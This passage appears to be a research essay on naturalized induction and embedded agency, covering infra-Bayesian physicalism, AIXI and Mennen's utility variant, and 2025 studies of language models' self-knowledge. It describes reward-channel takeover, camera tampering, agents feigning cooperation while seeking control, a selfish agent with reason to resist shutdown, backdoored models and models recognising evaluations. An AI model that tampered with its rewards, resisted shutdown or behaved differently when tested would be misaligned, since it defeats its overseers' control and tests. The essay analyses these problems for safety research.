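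Another approach is to penalise programs for computing time as well as length, since computing a zoo Earth means computing a whole alien civilisation too. Taylor doubted that this would be enough, because a program doesn't have to simulate the aliens in detail if it can reason briefly and abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo. Another reader asked how such a program could work out the content of the aliens' message without simulating them, which seems a fair question.

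The first commenter also suggested letting programs refer to the agent's own source code with almost no added description length. "The place where this code is running" would then be a very short locator, and the honest program would no longer need many extra bits to find its sensor. Infra-Bayesian physicalism takes a related approach to manipulation, based on which computations a world runs instead of where in that world the agent's data come from.

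## Locating the agent by its own program

An agent's source code could shorten a locator, and it could also help the agent locate itself. Some researchers want the agent to start out knowing its own program and to look for that program in every world it considers. If a world runs the program on some input, the agent can expect to receive that input there, and it can rule out living in any world that never runs the program.

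### Source code and the view from outside

People discussing Cai, Bensinger's toy agent on a grid of tiles, suggested two simple ways to do without a built-in bridge. The first gives the agent its own source code and a set of hypotheses about the world, each of which is a program. One hypothesis might be a cellular automaton containing a computer whose operating system runs the agent. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world develops in that way". To find one, it has to notice that some events in the world depend on others exactly as its program's outputs depend on its inputs. In doing so it discovers its own transistors, even if nobody has marked out the computer in advance and it doesn't know what a transistor is.

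The second suggestion is that the agent should predict itself from outside, as it would any other machine. Cai may struggle to relate its colours to tiles, but it could easily describe how another machine's camera, memory and printer respond to tiles, because those responses are all physical events. It could describe itself in the same way and predict that a certain machine will print "magenta".

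The person who suggested this called it a hack and suspected that it didn't work. One difficulty at the last step is that Cai can find out what the machine printed only by looking, so it still has to connect a printed word to its own data. If there are two such machines, it also has to know which one it is. But the approach would help with anvils, because an agent that predicts itself as it predicts other machines could watch an anvil crush its twin and conclude that an anvil would crush it too.

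### One choice, two machines

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory resembles the first suggestion. The agent compares policies, which are maps from inputs to outputs, by working out what would happen in all the worlds it considers if its program implemented each policy. It uses observations only as inputs to a policy, never to rule out worlds.

Suppose a machine runs the agent's program in each of the two rooms from the discussion of UDASSA. Each machine can accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $3 in room 2. If the machines receive the same input, one choice determines both outputs. The agent can prove that accepting leads to a total of $1 − $3 = −$2 and that refusing leads to $0, so it refuses. It doesn't need a probability of being in room 1, unlike the believer in UDASSA, who accepted the bet and lost.

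Suppose the machines can now see their room numbers. The agent has four maps to compare.

| Output on seeing "1" | Output on seeing "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | −$2 |
| Accept | Refuse | $1 |
| Refuse | Accept | −$3 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 |

The agent picks the second. This assumes the agent cares about the total, since a machine that wanted money only for itself would have to decide what "itself" meant. The search for proofs also brings back the $5 and $10 problem, in which an agent that knows its own code proves a misleading statement about the option it doesn't take.

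### What the source code leaves out

Bensinger wrote that no agent can represent itself completely, because the representation would have to include a representation of itself, and so on forever. One reader replied that programs do this all the time. A program can contain instructions for rebuilding its own full text, a trick known as *quining*. Another reader objected that a program's text is not the whole machine, since it leaves out the contents of the registers and main memory and the voltages in the circuits.

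The program's text may be enough for the agent to find the events that follow the program, but not to predict what a magnet will do to the chip. The agent would have to learn about its physical state as it learns about anything else in the world. In the Heating Up game, a theorem about only a program's map from inputs to outputs can't establish whether the program will set off the thermometer, because two programs can have the same map while one does far more computing.

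### Finding the agent by its behaviour

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that evidential and causal decision theory also need an account of self-location. Both evaluate "my" action, but neither specifies which physical events count as that action. Which events count can change what the theories recommend, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld thought theories like Dai's avoid the question because they evaluate the consequences of a program's output, wherever the program runs.

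Oesterheld also proposed a behaviourist answer for agents that do need one. It treats the agent's present decision as an algorithm. A physical process counts as an instance of the agent if the agent believes that the process gives a certain output exactly when the algorithm does, whatever happens inside the process. Oesterheld had at first been doubtful, because two processes with matching outputs might have different experiences, just as two methods of sorting a list can always produce the same result through quite different steps. This seems a small worry for decision-making, because if the outputs are certain to match, a choice about one settles the other.

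The proposal still needs an interpretation, which is a rule for reading an output off the physical world. A sensible rule might translate a certain voltage in a robot's motor cable as "forward". Under a contrived rule, the agent could be located in a rock, which is the same problem that arises when bridges are too free. Someone would again have to decide how heavily to penalise complicated rules.

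### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* replaces the interpretation with a mathematical test of whether a world runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel built it in four steps, starting by changing how the agent represents uncertainty.

An ordinary Bayesian has one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian has a set of them and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can bet $1 on heads at even odds and believes only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. In the worst case, the bet has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −$0.20, so the agent declines. A Bayesian who averaged the range to 0.55 would expect to gain $0.10 and would bet. Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability *Knightian*.

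The change helps when the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses, as is usual for an embedded agent. Kosoy gave an example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent sees a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a rule it could learn, but none of its hypotheses describes how the odd-numbered ones behave. If a Bayesian agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, it may fail to learn the rule for the even bits, because its mistakes about the odd ones distort the weights of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the probabilities of the odd bits unspecified and still learn the rule for the even ones.

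**Joint beliefs about physics and programs.** Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program under consideration. The agent can't run all these programs, so it is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics, and the two kinds of uncertainty are connected. Someone who has just typed a program into a computer knows neither its output nor the number that will appear on the screen, but expects them to match. The physical part can use any vocabulary, from tennis balls to quantum fields, and the vocabulary can differ between hypotheses. (Programs that never finish also get an imaginary output. This does no harm, because no physical event could contradict it.)

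**The bridge transform.** On this theory, a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Let y be an assignment of outputs to programs and x a physical state. The bridge transform adds a third item, α, a set of assignments that includes y and that x doesn't distinguish. Leaving probabilities aside, the transform allows a combination (y, α, x) if the original hypothesis allowed x together with every assignment in α. The world runs a program when all the assignments in α agree on that program's output.

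Take a single program P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that shows 0.

- Under the first hypothesis, the screen displays P's output. A screen showing 0 is possible only if P outputs 0, so α has to be {0}. The world runs P.
- Under the second hypothesis, the screen shows 0 whatever P outputs. Now α can be {0, 1}, which means that the world doesn't run P. But it can also be {0} or {1}, so the agent can't rule out that the world runs P somewhere else.

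When P's output affects only the probabilities of outcomes, the answer depends on how far the two cases overlap. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.2 if P outputs 0 and with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1. The overlap is 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that the world then has at most a 0.3 probability of not running P.

The test needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. With ordinary probabilities, almost every program counts as running all the time. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it has no alternative output to compare, so every world trivially counts as running that sum.

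To find itself, the agent applies the test to its own source code. Suppose it wants to know whether it would see a red room in the universe that a hypothesis describes. It takes its own code with the input "red room" and supposes first that the output is "raise the left hand", then that it is "raise the right hand". If the universe would look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

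In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies of the program makes no difference. She supports this with a version of the thick-wires puzzle, in which a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and it's hard to say whether it is running one copy of an AI or two. In her theory, a universe either runs the program on a given history or doesn't, or does so with some probability. A universe can run it on both a red room and a green room, and there are then two copies in the sense that they see different things.

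The agent's goal is to minimise a loss function that depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own code on pleasant inputs. A diamond maximiser starts from a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and wants the world to run simulations of that physics that contain a lot of diamond. The theory deals with ontology identification in this way because the goal refers to the same programs whether the universe turns out to consist of atoms or of strings.

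It also means a simulated diamond is as good as any other. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that her agents can't prefer one to the other, since both run the same computations. She said some people might find this objectionable and others liberating. The theory can't express a person's preference for their children to live outside a simulation.

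### Choosing a policy and scoring a program

The agent chooses between policies much as an updateless agent does. For each policy, which is a map from histories to actions, it supposes that its source code implements that policy, applies the bridge transform to its hypotheses, and finds the worst expected loss.

But Kosoy and Appel depart from Dai's theory on false memories. Suppose someone runs the agent's code with a made-up memory of a hundred days in a laboratory. An updateless agent treats its output there as one more consequence of its policy. It must then allow that its own memories may be fake, so it can't learn from them. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for its output on a history only if the world also ran it on every earlier stage of that history and the actions in the history are the ones it would have taken. Sleep doesn't violate this condition, because only the order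 of observations and actions counts. They call the definition tentative because they had proved only one result in its favour.

The theory also provides a score for programs. Fix a prior, a loss function and a baseline way of drawing policies at random. The intelligence of a program G is

g(G) = −log Pr[a random policy has a loss no greater than that of G's own policy].

If only one random policy in 1,024 can match a program, the program scores 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. This score is close to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, but it ranks policies rather than outcomes. It also offers the kind of rating Soares wanted, one for an agent that the world itself runs. It isn't yet a complete standard, because nobody has settled on a natural prior over these hypotheses. There is also no physicalist version of AIXI, and the score doesn't apply to uncomputable agents like AIXI because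 they have no source code to look for.

### What the theory is meant to repair

The main claim is that hypotheses no longer need a locator. Kosoy and Appel think the locator in a Solomonoff program probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. They argue that extra bits can hurt an agent much more than a predictor, in reply to the objection that a few thousand extra bits cause a predictor at most a few thousand bits' worth of mistakes. An agent that must guess an n-bit password, with no reward until it succeeds, may need about 2^n attempts, which is about a million for 20 bits.

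The agent still needs information to locate itself, and the designers supply it by giving the agent its own source code. This seems reasonable, since the designers know what program they wrote.

A second claim is that dualistic agents give more weight than physicalist agents to exceptions to physics that are simple to an observer but complicated in physical terms. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. A dualistic agent can describe this event briefly, so it gives noticeable weight to the hypothesis that physics changes when all the pixels are black. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicalist agent would have to describe the exception in terms of particles or fields, including what makes this lump of matter a camera attached to this program. That might take many thousands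 of bits, so the weight would be negligible.

The agent can also reason about its own origins. A dualistic agent takes its existence for granted, so it doesn't need evolution or the history of computing to explain it. A physicalist hypothesis may describe a world with no copy of the agent, where its choices make no difference. The agent therefore acts mainly on hypotheses that predict its existence. Hypotheses that run its code on every possible input also have little influence, because everything happens under them whatever the agent does.

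Kosoy and Appel are more cautious about manipulated predictions. They claim that manipulators could still build simulations but would lose the advantage of a short description of the agent's location, so their hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the hypothesis without manipulation.

For work on a Friendly optimisation process, the most useful feature of this framework may be that goals are about computations, so they have the same form whichever agent has them. A dualistic agent's goals refer to its own actions and observations, which makes it awkward to ask whether a robot and its user want the same thing. Kosoy has built a proposal for aligning AI, called Physicalist Superimitation, on this framework.

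### Monotonicity

The original theory has the strange consequence that it is pointless for the agent to want a program not to run. In the example of the screen that always shows 0, the agent couldn't rule out that the world runs P, and the same is true of every program, because any description of the world might leave out finer detail that runs further programs. Kosoy told Filan that there might be something beneath the quantum fields that encodes suffering people. The agent judges by the worst case, which is always that the unwanted program runs anyway.

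The loss function therefore has to obey the *monotonicity principle*, meaning the loss can't go up if a world runs more computations and nothing else changes. A hypothetical selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one.

| What the world runs | Losses the principle allows | Losses it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Neither experience | 10 | 5 |
| Red only | 7 | 7 |
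| Green only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

The agent may prefer green to red. But it can't prefer no experience to red, as it would in the last column, where no experience has a loss of 5 and red has a loss of 7. Adding red to green also can't increase the loss.

Death is then the worst outcome for a selfish agent. The agent would avoid the anvil, provided its hypotheses were right about what anvils do to computers. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, and it could never object to extra copies of itself. For an agent that cares about the world at large, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, separate world can never be bad on balance.

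People don't seem to be like this, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four possible explanations, roughly from most to least plausible. Humans may not be physicalists, and may need a theory of dualistic agents in a physical universe. The mathematics may be wrong somewhere. People who prefer death to a bad life may assign some probability to an afterlife, since nobody can be certain that death is the end. Or the principle may be correct, and people should accept it.

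They also argued that an AI that obeyed the principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the end of the world and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, but would usually have no incentive to do so. They noted one exception. An AI seeking a compromise between users might give each a private world, and Alice's could contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

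This seems too optimistic. An AI doesn't need an incentive to cause suffering if it has no reason to avoid it. Suppose the most efficient way to plan a hospital is to simulate thousands of patients in enough detail that they suffer. Running the simulation adds computations and removes none, so under the principle it can't count against the plan. Most people would want a Friendly optimisation process to treat the suffering as a very serious objection.

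About a year after publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but that the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) revises the transform to remove the principle, using mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy. This *conservative* bridge transform starts from the combinations that the original transform allows, keeps those with the largest sets α, and adds back only what consistency requires. Larger sets mean fewer programs running. For the screen that always shows 0, the original transform allowed {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, while the new one leaves only {0, 1}. The agent can now conclude that the world doesn't run P, so it can sensibly want P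 not to run.

The agent can also want to avoid simulating the patients in the hospital example. Ogren suggests that it would use rough methods to narrow down what a suffering mind would do, without running the detailed computation. He adds that too much fear of such computations could hinder learning, so designers might have to exempt a single trusted computer.

Ruling out possibilities should normally only narrow an agent's conclusions, but under the revision it can bring back a conclusion the agent had already excluded. Suppose the agent with the blank screen has ruled out that the world runs P, and then learns, perhaps by a mathematical argument, that P outputs 0. Only the assignment 0 remains, so α has to be {0}, and the agent must conclude that the world does run P. Ogren's own counterexample has this structure, and he acknowledges that the original transform doesn't behave this way.

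One could defend the new conclusion on the grounds that the agent is part of the world, so once it knows P's output, its memory contains a physical record of that output. Kosoy and Appel had made a similar point when they asked whether there is an objective fact about which computations a world runs. But in 2021 they also considered avoiding monotonicity by keeping only the largest sets, and expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way. Ogren treats the monotonicity problem as solved, but nobody has shown whether Kosoy and Appel's worry was justified.

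The change also affects the theory's most ambitious application. Kosoy told Filan that her framework could remove the philosophical confusion around quantum mechanics by letting every measurable quantity have a definite value while leaving the correlations between them open. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". According to Ogren, several of the paper's proofs rely on monotonicity, so someone would have to check which results hold without it.

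Neither version has a proof that an agent using it would learn to do well. Kosoy expected simple guarantees to be achievable. For example, an agent that could identify its universe through an experiment with almost no downside should do about as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, Ogren still described the missing theory of learning as the biggest gap, and he noted that formal guarantees would need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which an embedded agent can't take for granted. The work has also received little outside scrutiny. Several readers of the original post wrote that they wanted to understand it but couldn't get through the mathematics.

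## Whether the problem must be solved first

In Kosoy's theory, an agent's goal refers to the computations that the world runs, whereas AIXI's goal refers only to numbers that reach it through its input channel. The disagreement over naturalized induction is partly about whether designers can make an agent's goal refer to more than its input while leaving the agent dualistic. People also disagree about whether a theory of embedded agents has to exist before anyone builds very powerful systems. Those who think the theory can wait expect such systems to learn what they need to know about themselves.

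### Why AIXI's goal is about its inputs

AIXI's formula adds up rewards regardless of what caused them. A reward from a person pressing a button counts the same as an equal reward from a wire that the robot has attached to its own reward line.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja pictures AIXI's rewards as bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible but can't connect them to any pattern in the environment.

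The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has the same feature, since it also adds up observed rewards. Suppose an environment gives a medical robot a total reward of 0.6 for curing every patient and 1 for taking over the channel that carries its rewards. The measure ranks a robot that takes over the channel above one that cures every patient.

Better sensors make cheating harder without removing the incentive. Soares points out that an agent of this kind achieves what its designers want only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. Suppose making a diamond takes 100 units of effort and fooling each sensor takes 30. Three sensors are too few, since fooling them all takes 90. A fourth raises the effort to 120, which is enough until the agent finds an easier way to cheat.

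Punishing attempts to cheat may only postpone them. Soares expects that once the agent's leading hypotheses all imply that people control the rewards, it will keep those people happy while it looks for a way to take control. He concludes that no general patch exists as long as the goal is about what the agent observes.

### Mennen's variant

Anja's remedy was to replace the rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations, which can give lower utility to actions that look like tampering. But the function still depends only on what the agent sees and does, and Alex Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions against tampering.

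Mennen proposed a bigger change in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A world's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so he defined utility over those two things. AIXI's usual formula hides the programs by first adding them up into a probability for each string of percepts. Mennen moved the rewards back inside the sum over programs, where he could replace them. In the notation used for AIXI earlier, U(q, y) takes the place of the total reward V(p, q):

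Mennen's policy = argmax_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, y)

Here y is the full sequence of actions that policy p takes in the world of program q, and U gives the value of everything that happens in that world. Programs still drop out when they print a percept the agent did not receive. The agent can therefore still use its observations to infer which world it is probably in, but they no longer determine how good that world is.

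Suppose a robot has a camera pointed at a tray. The robot can mine one diamond and put it in the tray, or hang a photograph of ten diamonds in front of the camera.

| Action | Diamonds on camera | Diamonds in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Mine a diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Hang the photograph | 10 | 0 |

If AIXI is rewarded for each diamond its camera shows, it hangs a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. Mennen's agent mines a diamond instead, because its utility function U counts the diamonds in the world that the program q describes. Mennen claims that his agent is in no danger of *wireheading*, or taking over its own reward signal.

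The new rule requires U to be bounded, because the sum might otherwise be infinite. A program of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n), so it would add 1 to the sum if its world were worth 2^n, and there could be infinitely many such programs.

AIXI's horizon also causes trouble, because AIXI looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In Soares's example, pressing a button loses 1 unit of reward, gains 10 at the last step within that horizon, and loses 100 one step later. AIXI calculates a net gain of 9 for each press and keeps pressing, although each press loses 91 overall.

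A utility function over everything that happens can't ignore later steps like this, so Mennen let the actions continue forever, which allows endless delay. In his example, the agent can choose a or b at each step. If it first chooses b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never chooses b, its utility is 0. Choosing b at step 10 gives a utility of 0.9, but waiting until step 11 gives about 0.909. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent waits forever and gets 0.

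Mennen avoids this by requiring the utility of an endless sequence of actions to be the limit of the utilities of sequences that match it for more and more steps. His example breaks this condition because the value of waiting approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, but waiting forever is worth 0. Someone who rejects the condition can have the agent choose a policy at the start whose utility is very close to the best possible, and then follow it permanently.

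### Could the agent mistake its camera for the world?

Mennen's formula shows that a dualistic agent can have a goal about something other than its inputs. Bensinger accepted this when a commenter asked why a dualistic AI couldn't try to make as many paperclips as possible according to its model of the world. But he worried about how such an agent would understand its own sensors. AIXI might tamper with its camera to change its experiences, and he thought an agent that cares about the world might do the same because it thinks this changes the world, though he didn't claim to know that it would.

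Two of the robot's programs make his worry more precise:

- Program S says that the photograph blocks the camera's view of the tray.
- Program R says that hanging the photograph puts ten diamonds in the tray, and that taking it down removes them.

Suppose both programs print the same images for every possible sequence of actions. Then no observation can change the odds between them, and those odds always depend only on the programs' lengths. Mining is worth 1 under either program. Hanging the photograph is worth 0 under S and 10 under R, so Mennen's agent hangs it instead of mining if R has more than 10% of the weight.

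If R is 20 bits longer than S, its share is about a millionth and the agent mines. A gap that large seems likely, since R needs a special law by which paper creates diamonds. However, Kosoy and Appel's argument about the towel over the camera gives Bensinger some support. "Whatever the camera shows is real" is a short rule for an agent that treats its camera images as basic data, but a very long one when written in terms of particles. An embedded agent that had to describe its camera as a physical object would have a stronger reason to reject R.

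Mennen's agent also can't have certain goals about itself because, as in the Heating Up game, its programs contain no record of the computing behind each action. Designers could give it the goal of making diamonds, but not of doing so without overheating its processor. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar difficulty about agents meant to have little effect on the world. An agent's memory is physical, so it can't entirely avoid affecting the physical world. A rule that lets it use only its own hardware might still let it turn its motherboard into a radio.

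### Finding the diamonds

Mennen leaves the hardest part of his design to U, which has to determine everything that happens in a program's world and how desirable it is. Every program that could produce the agent's data is a candidate, and these programs can represent the world in completely different ways. U has to identify the diamonds in all of them, so it depends on ontology identification.

Soares and Fallenstein used diamonds as their example to avoid arguments about human values. Soares defines the score as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. If 1,000 atoms meet this condition for ten seconds, the score is 10,000 atom-seconds. The definition is exact, but it assumes that the world model contains countable atoms and bonds.

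Suppose self-location is solved, so that the agent knows which machine it is and which events are its choices. It gives 1% of its weight to a program that keeps a list of atoms and 99% to a program based on quantum physics, which has no such list. It can use either a press that makes ten diamonds whichever program is right, or a furnace that makes 100 if the quantum program is right and none if it isn't.

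| Way of scoring | Press | Furnace |
|---|---|---|
| U recognises diamonds in both programs | 10 | 99 |
| U looks for a list of atoms and otherwise returns 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the second way of scoring, the agent uses the press. It is 99% sure that the furnace would be better, but it acts only on the theory it thinks is almost certainly false, because that is the only theory in which it can find anything to care about. A perfect account of where the agent is would not correct this choice.

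Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model has some part that corresponds to water. But the match may be complicated, with many borderline cases. During a chemical reaction, for example, a carbon atom may be only partly bound to its fourth neighbour. How one counts such an atom might matter a great deal to an agent searching for the easiest way to raise its score, though it hardly matters to a jeweller.

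The agent could learn the goal from labelled examples instead. Soares and Fallenstein note that labels attached to parts of a world model stop working if the model's basic terms change. Labels attached to observations last longer, but the agent then has to work out which objects the observations show. It may also learn the wrong thing. It might learn to build simple machines that imitate happiness from pictures of happy people labelled "good". Soares and Fallenstein want a system that can notice such gaps in its examples and ask about them.

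Self-location and ontology identification are therefore separate problems. Kosoy and Appel try to solve both at once, but their approach treats a simulated diamond as a real one. Wyeth thinks AIXI's philosophical faults are overstated, yet he is close to its critics in taking the placement of goals seriously. He believes any rigorous theory of AI safety would probably have to rest on a good understanding of an embedded version of AIXI, if only to attach the goal to the right thing in the agent's model of the world.

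People who think dualism is harmless might change their minds if someone proved that Mennen's agent still prefers the photograph in a wide range of worlds, however much evidence it has, even when U recognises diamonds correctly. Critics of dualism should reconsider if a dualistic agent with a goal about atoms in a simulated world discovered that the atoms were made of something else, yet kept making real diamonds and didn't tamper with its camera. A result that covered many kinds of physics would be more convincing than success in one simulation.

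### Which work can wait

Even if Wyeth and the critics are right about what a rigorous theory would require, people might not need the theory first. When Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 for developing the theory first, they regarded superintelligent systems as still firmly in the domain of futurism. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought not preparing at all would be much riskier.

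They also suggested a way to decide which problems could be left to AI systems. Computer vision is one such problem, because a good automated engineer could improve a vision system even if its own vision were poor, and most agents would benefit from seeing better, whatever their goals. Designing systems that accept correction is not, because a system with a reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to remove that reason.

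A capable system has reason to solve only part of naturalized induction by itself. Almost any agent would benefit from an accurate picture of its own hardware, so a capable one has a reason to acquire one without help. But an agent whose goal is attached to the wrong part of the world has no reason to correct the goal. If the urgent problems are the ones an agent has no reason to fix itself, attaching goals to the world is more urgent than getting an agent to recognise its own chip.

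The commenter V_V made the stronger claim that computable relatives of AIXI could easily represent themselves as part of the environment, and he thought fatal mistakes were the harder problem. AIXItl shows that making an agent computable isn't enough. But people can now test V_V's broader idea that a practical learner may come to model itself without a special theory.

### What language models learn about themselves

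Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including text about computers and language models, but their developers give them no formal theory of self-location. Several studies from 2025 examined what the models know about themselves without one.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing the behaviour to them. Some models learned from economic choices that always favoured the riskier option, and others from code with security flaws. When later asked about themselves, the models often described their behaviour correctly, and one described the code it wrote as insecure. The researchers also gave some models a *backdoor*, an unusual behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't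 state what the trigger was.

Jack Lindsey's experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), is closer to holding a magnet to AIXI's chip. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a particular concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the most effective setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the change and named the concept about 20% of the time.

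In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify the situation they are in. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Gemini's score means it has an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation.

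Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may understate what current systems can do. Even these figures give V_V's view some support, because ordinary training produced systems with some usable knowledge of their own habits, internal states and circumstances without anyone first defining a bridge hypothesis. This is evidence against the view that learned systems would have no picture of themselves without a theory.

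But that prediction was never part of the agenda, which was about whether people could make such systems safe. The studies provide much less evidence about this. A model that notices one injected thought in five still misses most of them, and one that knows it has a backdoor but can't name the trigger hasn't given its developers enough information to avoid it. The studies also mostly test whether models can describe or classify things, whereas an agent deciding whether to accept a change to its own code has to predict the effects of the change and act on that prediction.

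Needham and colleagues' result strengthens part of the case for theory. If a system can tell tests from real use, a thousand good test results may only show how it behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. The tests would then be an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2013. But the study measured whether models could recognise tests, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it.

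Capable systems might also help find the missing theory. This seems most promising for proofs, because people or simple programs can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Definitions are harder to check. Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle followed from their definition of what it means to run a program, but it conflicts with what most people want. People discovered this conflict by working out what the definition implied, and checking the proof would not have revealed it. An AI system could help find such implications faster, but people would still have to decide which ones they could accept.

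### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI, which did more than any other organisation to promote the case for solving the theory first, has largely stopped working on that theory. By MIRI's account, from 2013 it focused mainly on researching the foundations of agency and getting the wider field of alignment off to a good start. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to new, engineering-heavy alignment projects, which lasted until 2020. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its ambitions in alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy.

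In its strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and made public communication and policy its priorities. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

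The Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways. They still praised the team's work and called the problem one of the most crucial that humanity faces.

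At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It planned to spend roughly $8 million in 2026, including about $2.3 million on research, and much of that research was on governance. Money has since become less of a constraint. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI said it could now hire and pursue ambitious plans with more confidence, but didn't mention a return to foundations research.

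This history is weak evidence against the claim that theory has to come first. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on finishing the theory in time, which is different from deciding that it is unnecessary. If powerful systems need a theory that won't be ready, it makes sense to campaign against building them, as MIRI now does. Garrabrant had also said that his way of working was more likely to help if powerful AI was a long way off.

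The history does count against the agenda's hope for immediate progress. Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems partly because useful advances seemed close, though they doubted that anyone could be sure of solving them fully. Researchers have since made real advances, including better versions of reflective oracles and infra-Bayesian physicalism, but the agenda's main questions about naturalized induction are still open more than a decade later. Any proposal to wait for the theory has to account for how long that might take.

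### What would change minds about the order of work

People who want theory first would have good reason to reconsider if learned systems could reliably predict the effects of changes to themselves. To test this, researchers could prepare changes to a model's internal workings, including improvements and kinds of change it had never met in training. Before making each change, they would ask the model how its behaviour would differ afterwards and whether it would still pursue its assigned goal, in a way that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. Accurate answers over several generations of models would show that learning can supply much of what self-modification requires.

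The same experiment could change the minds of people who expect learning to be enough. Suppose the predictions were excellent for small changes but failed badly once a change made the model much more capable. If a formal theory had predicted which changes would cause the failures, it would have provided information that testing alone could not. Naturalized induction has not yet produced such a prediction about a system in use.
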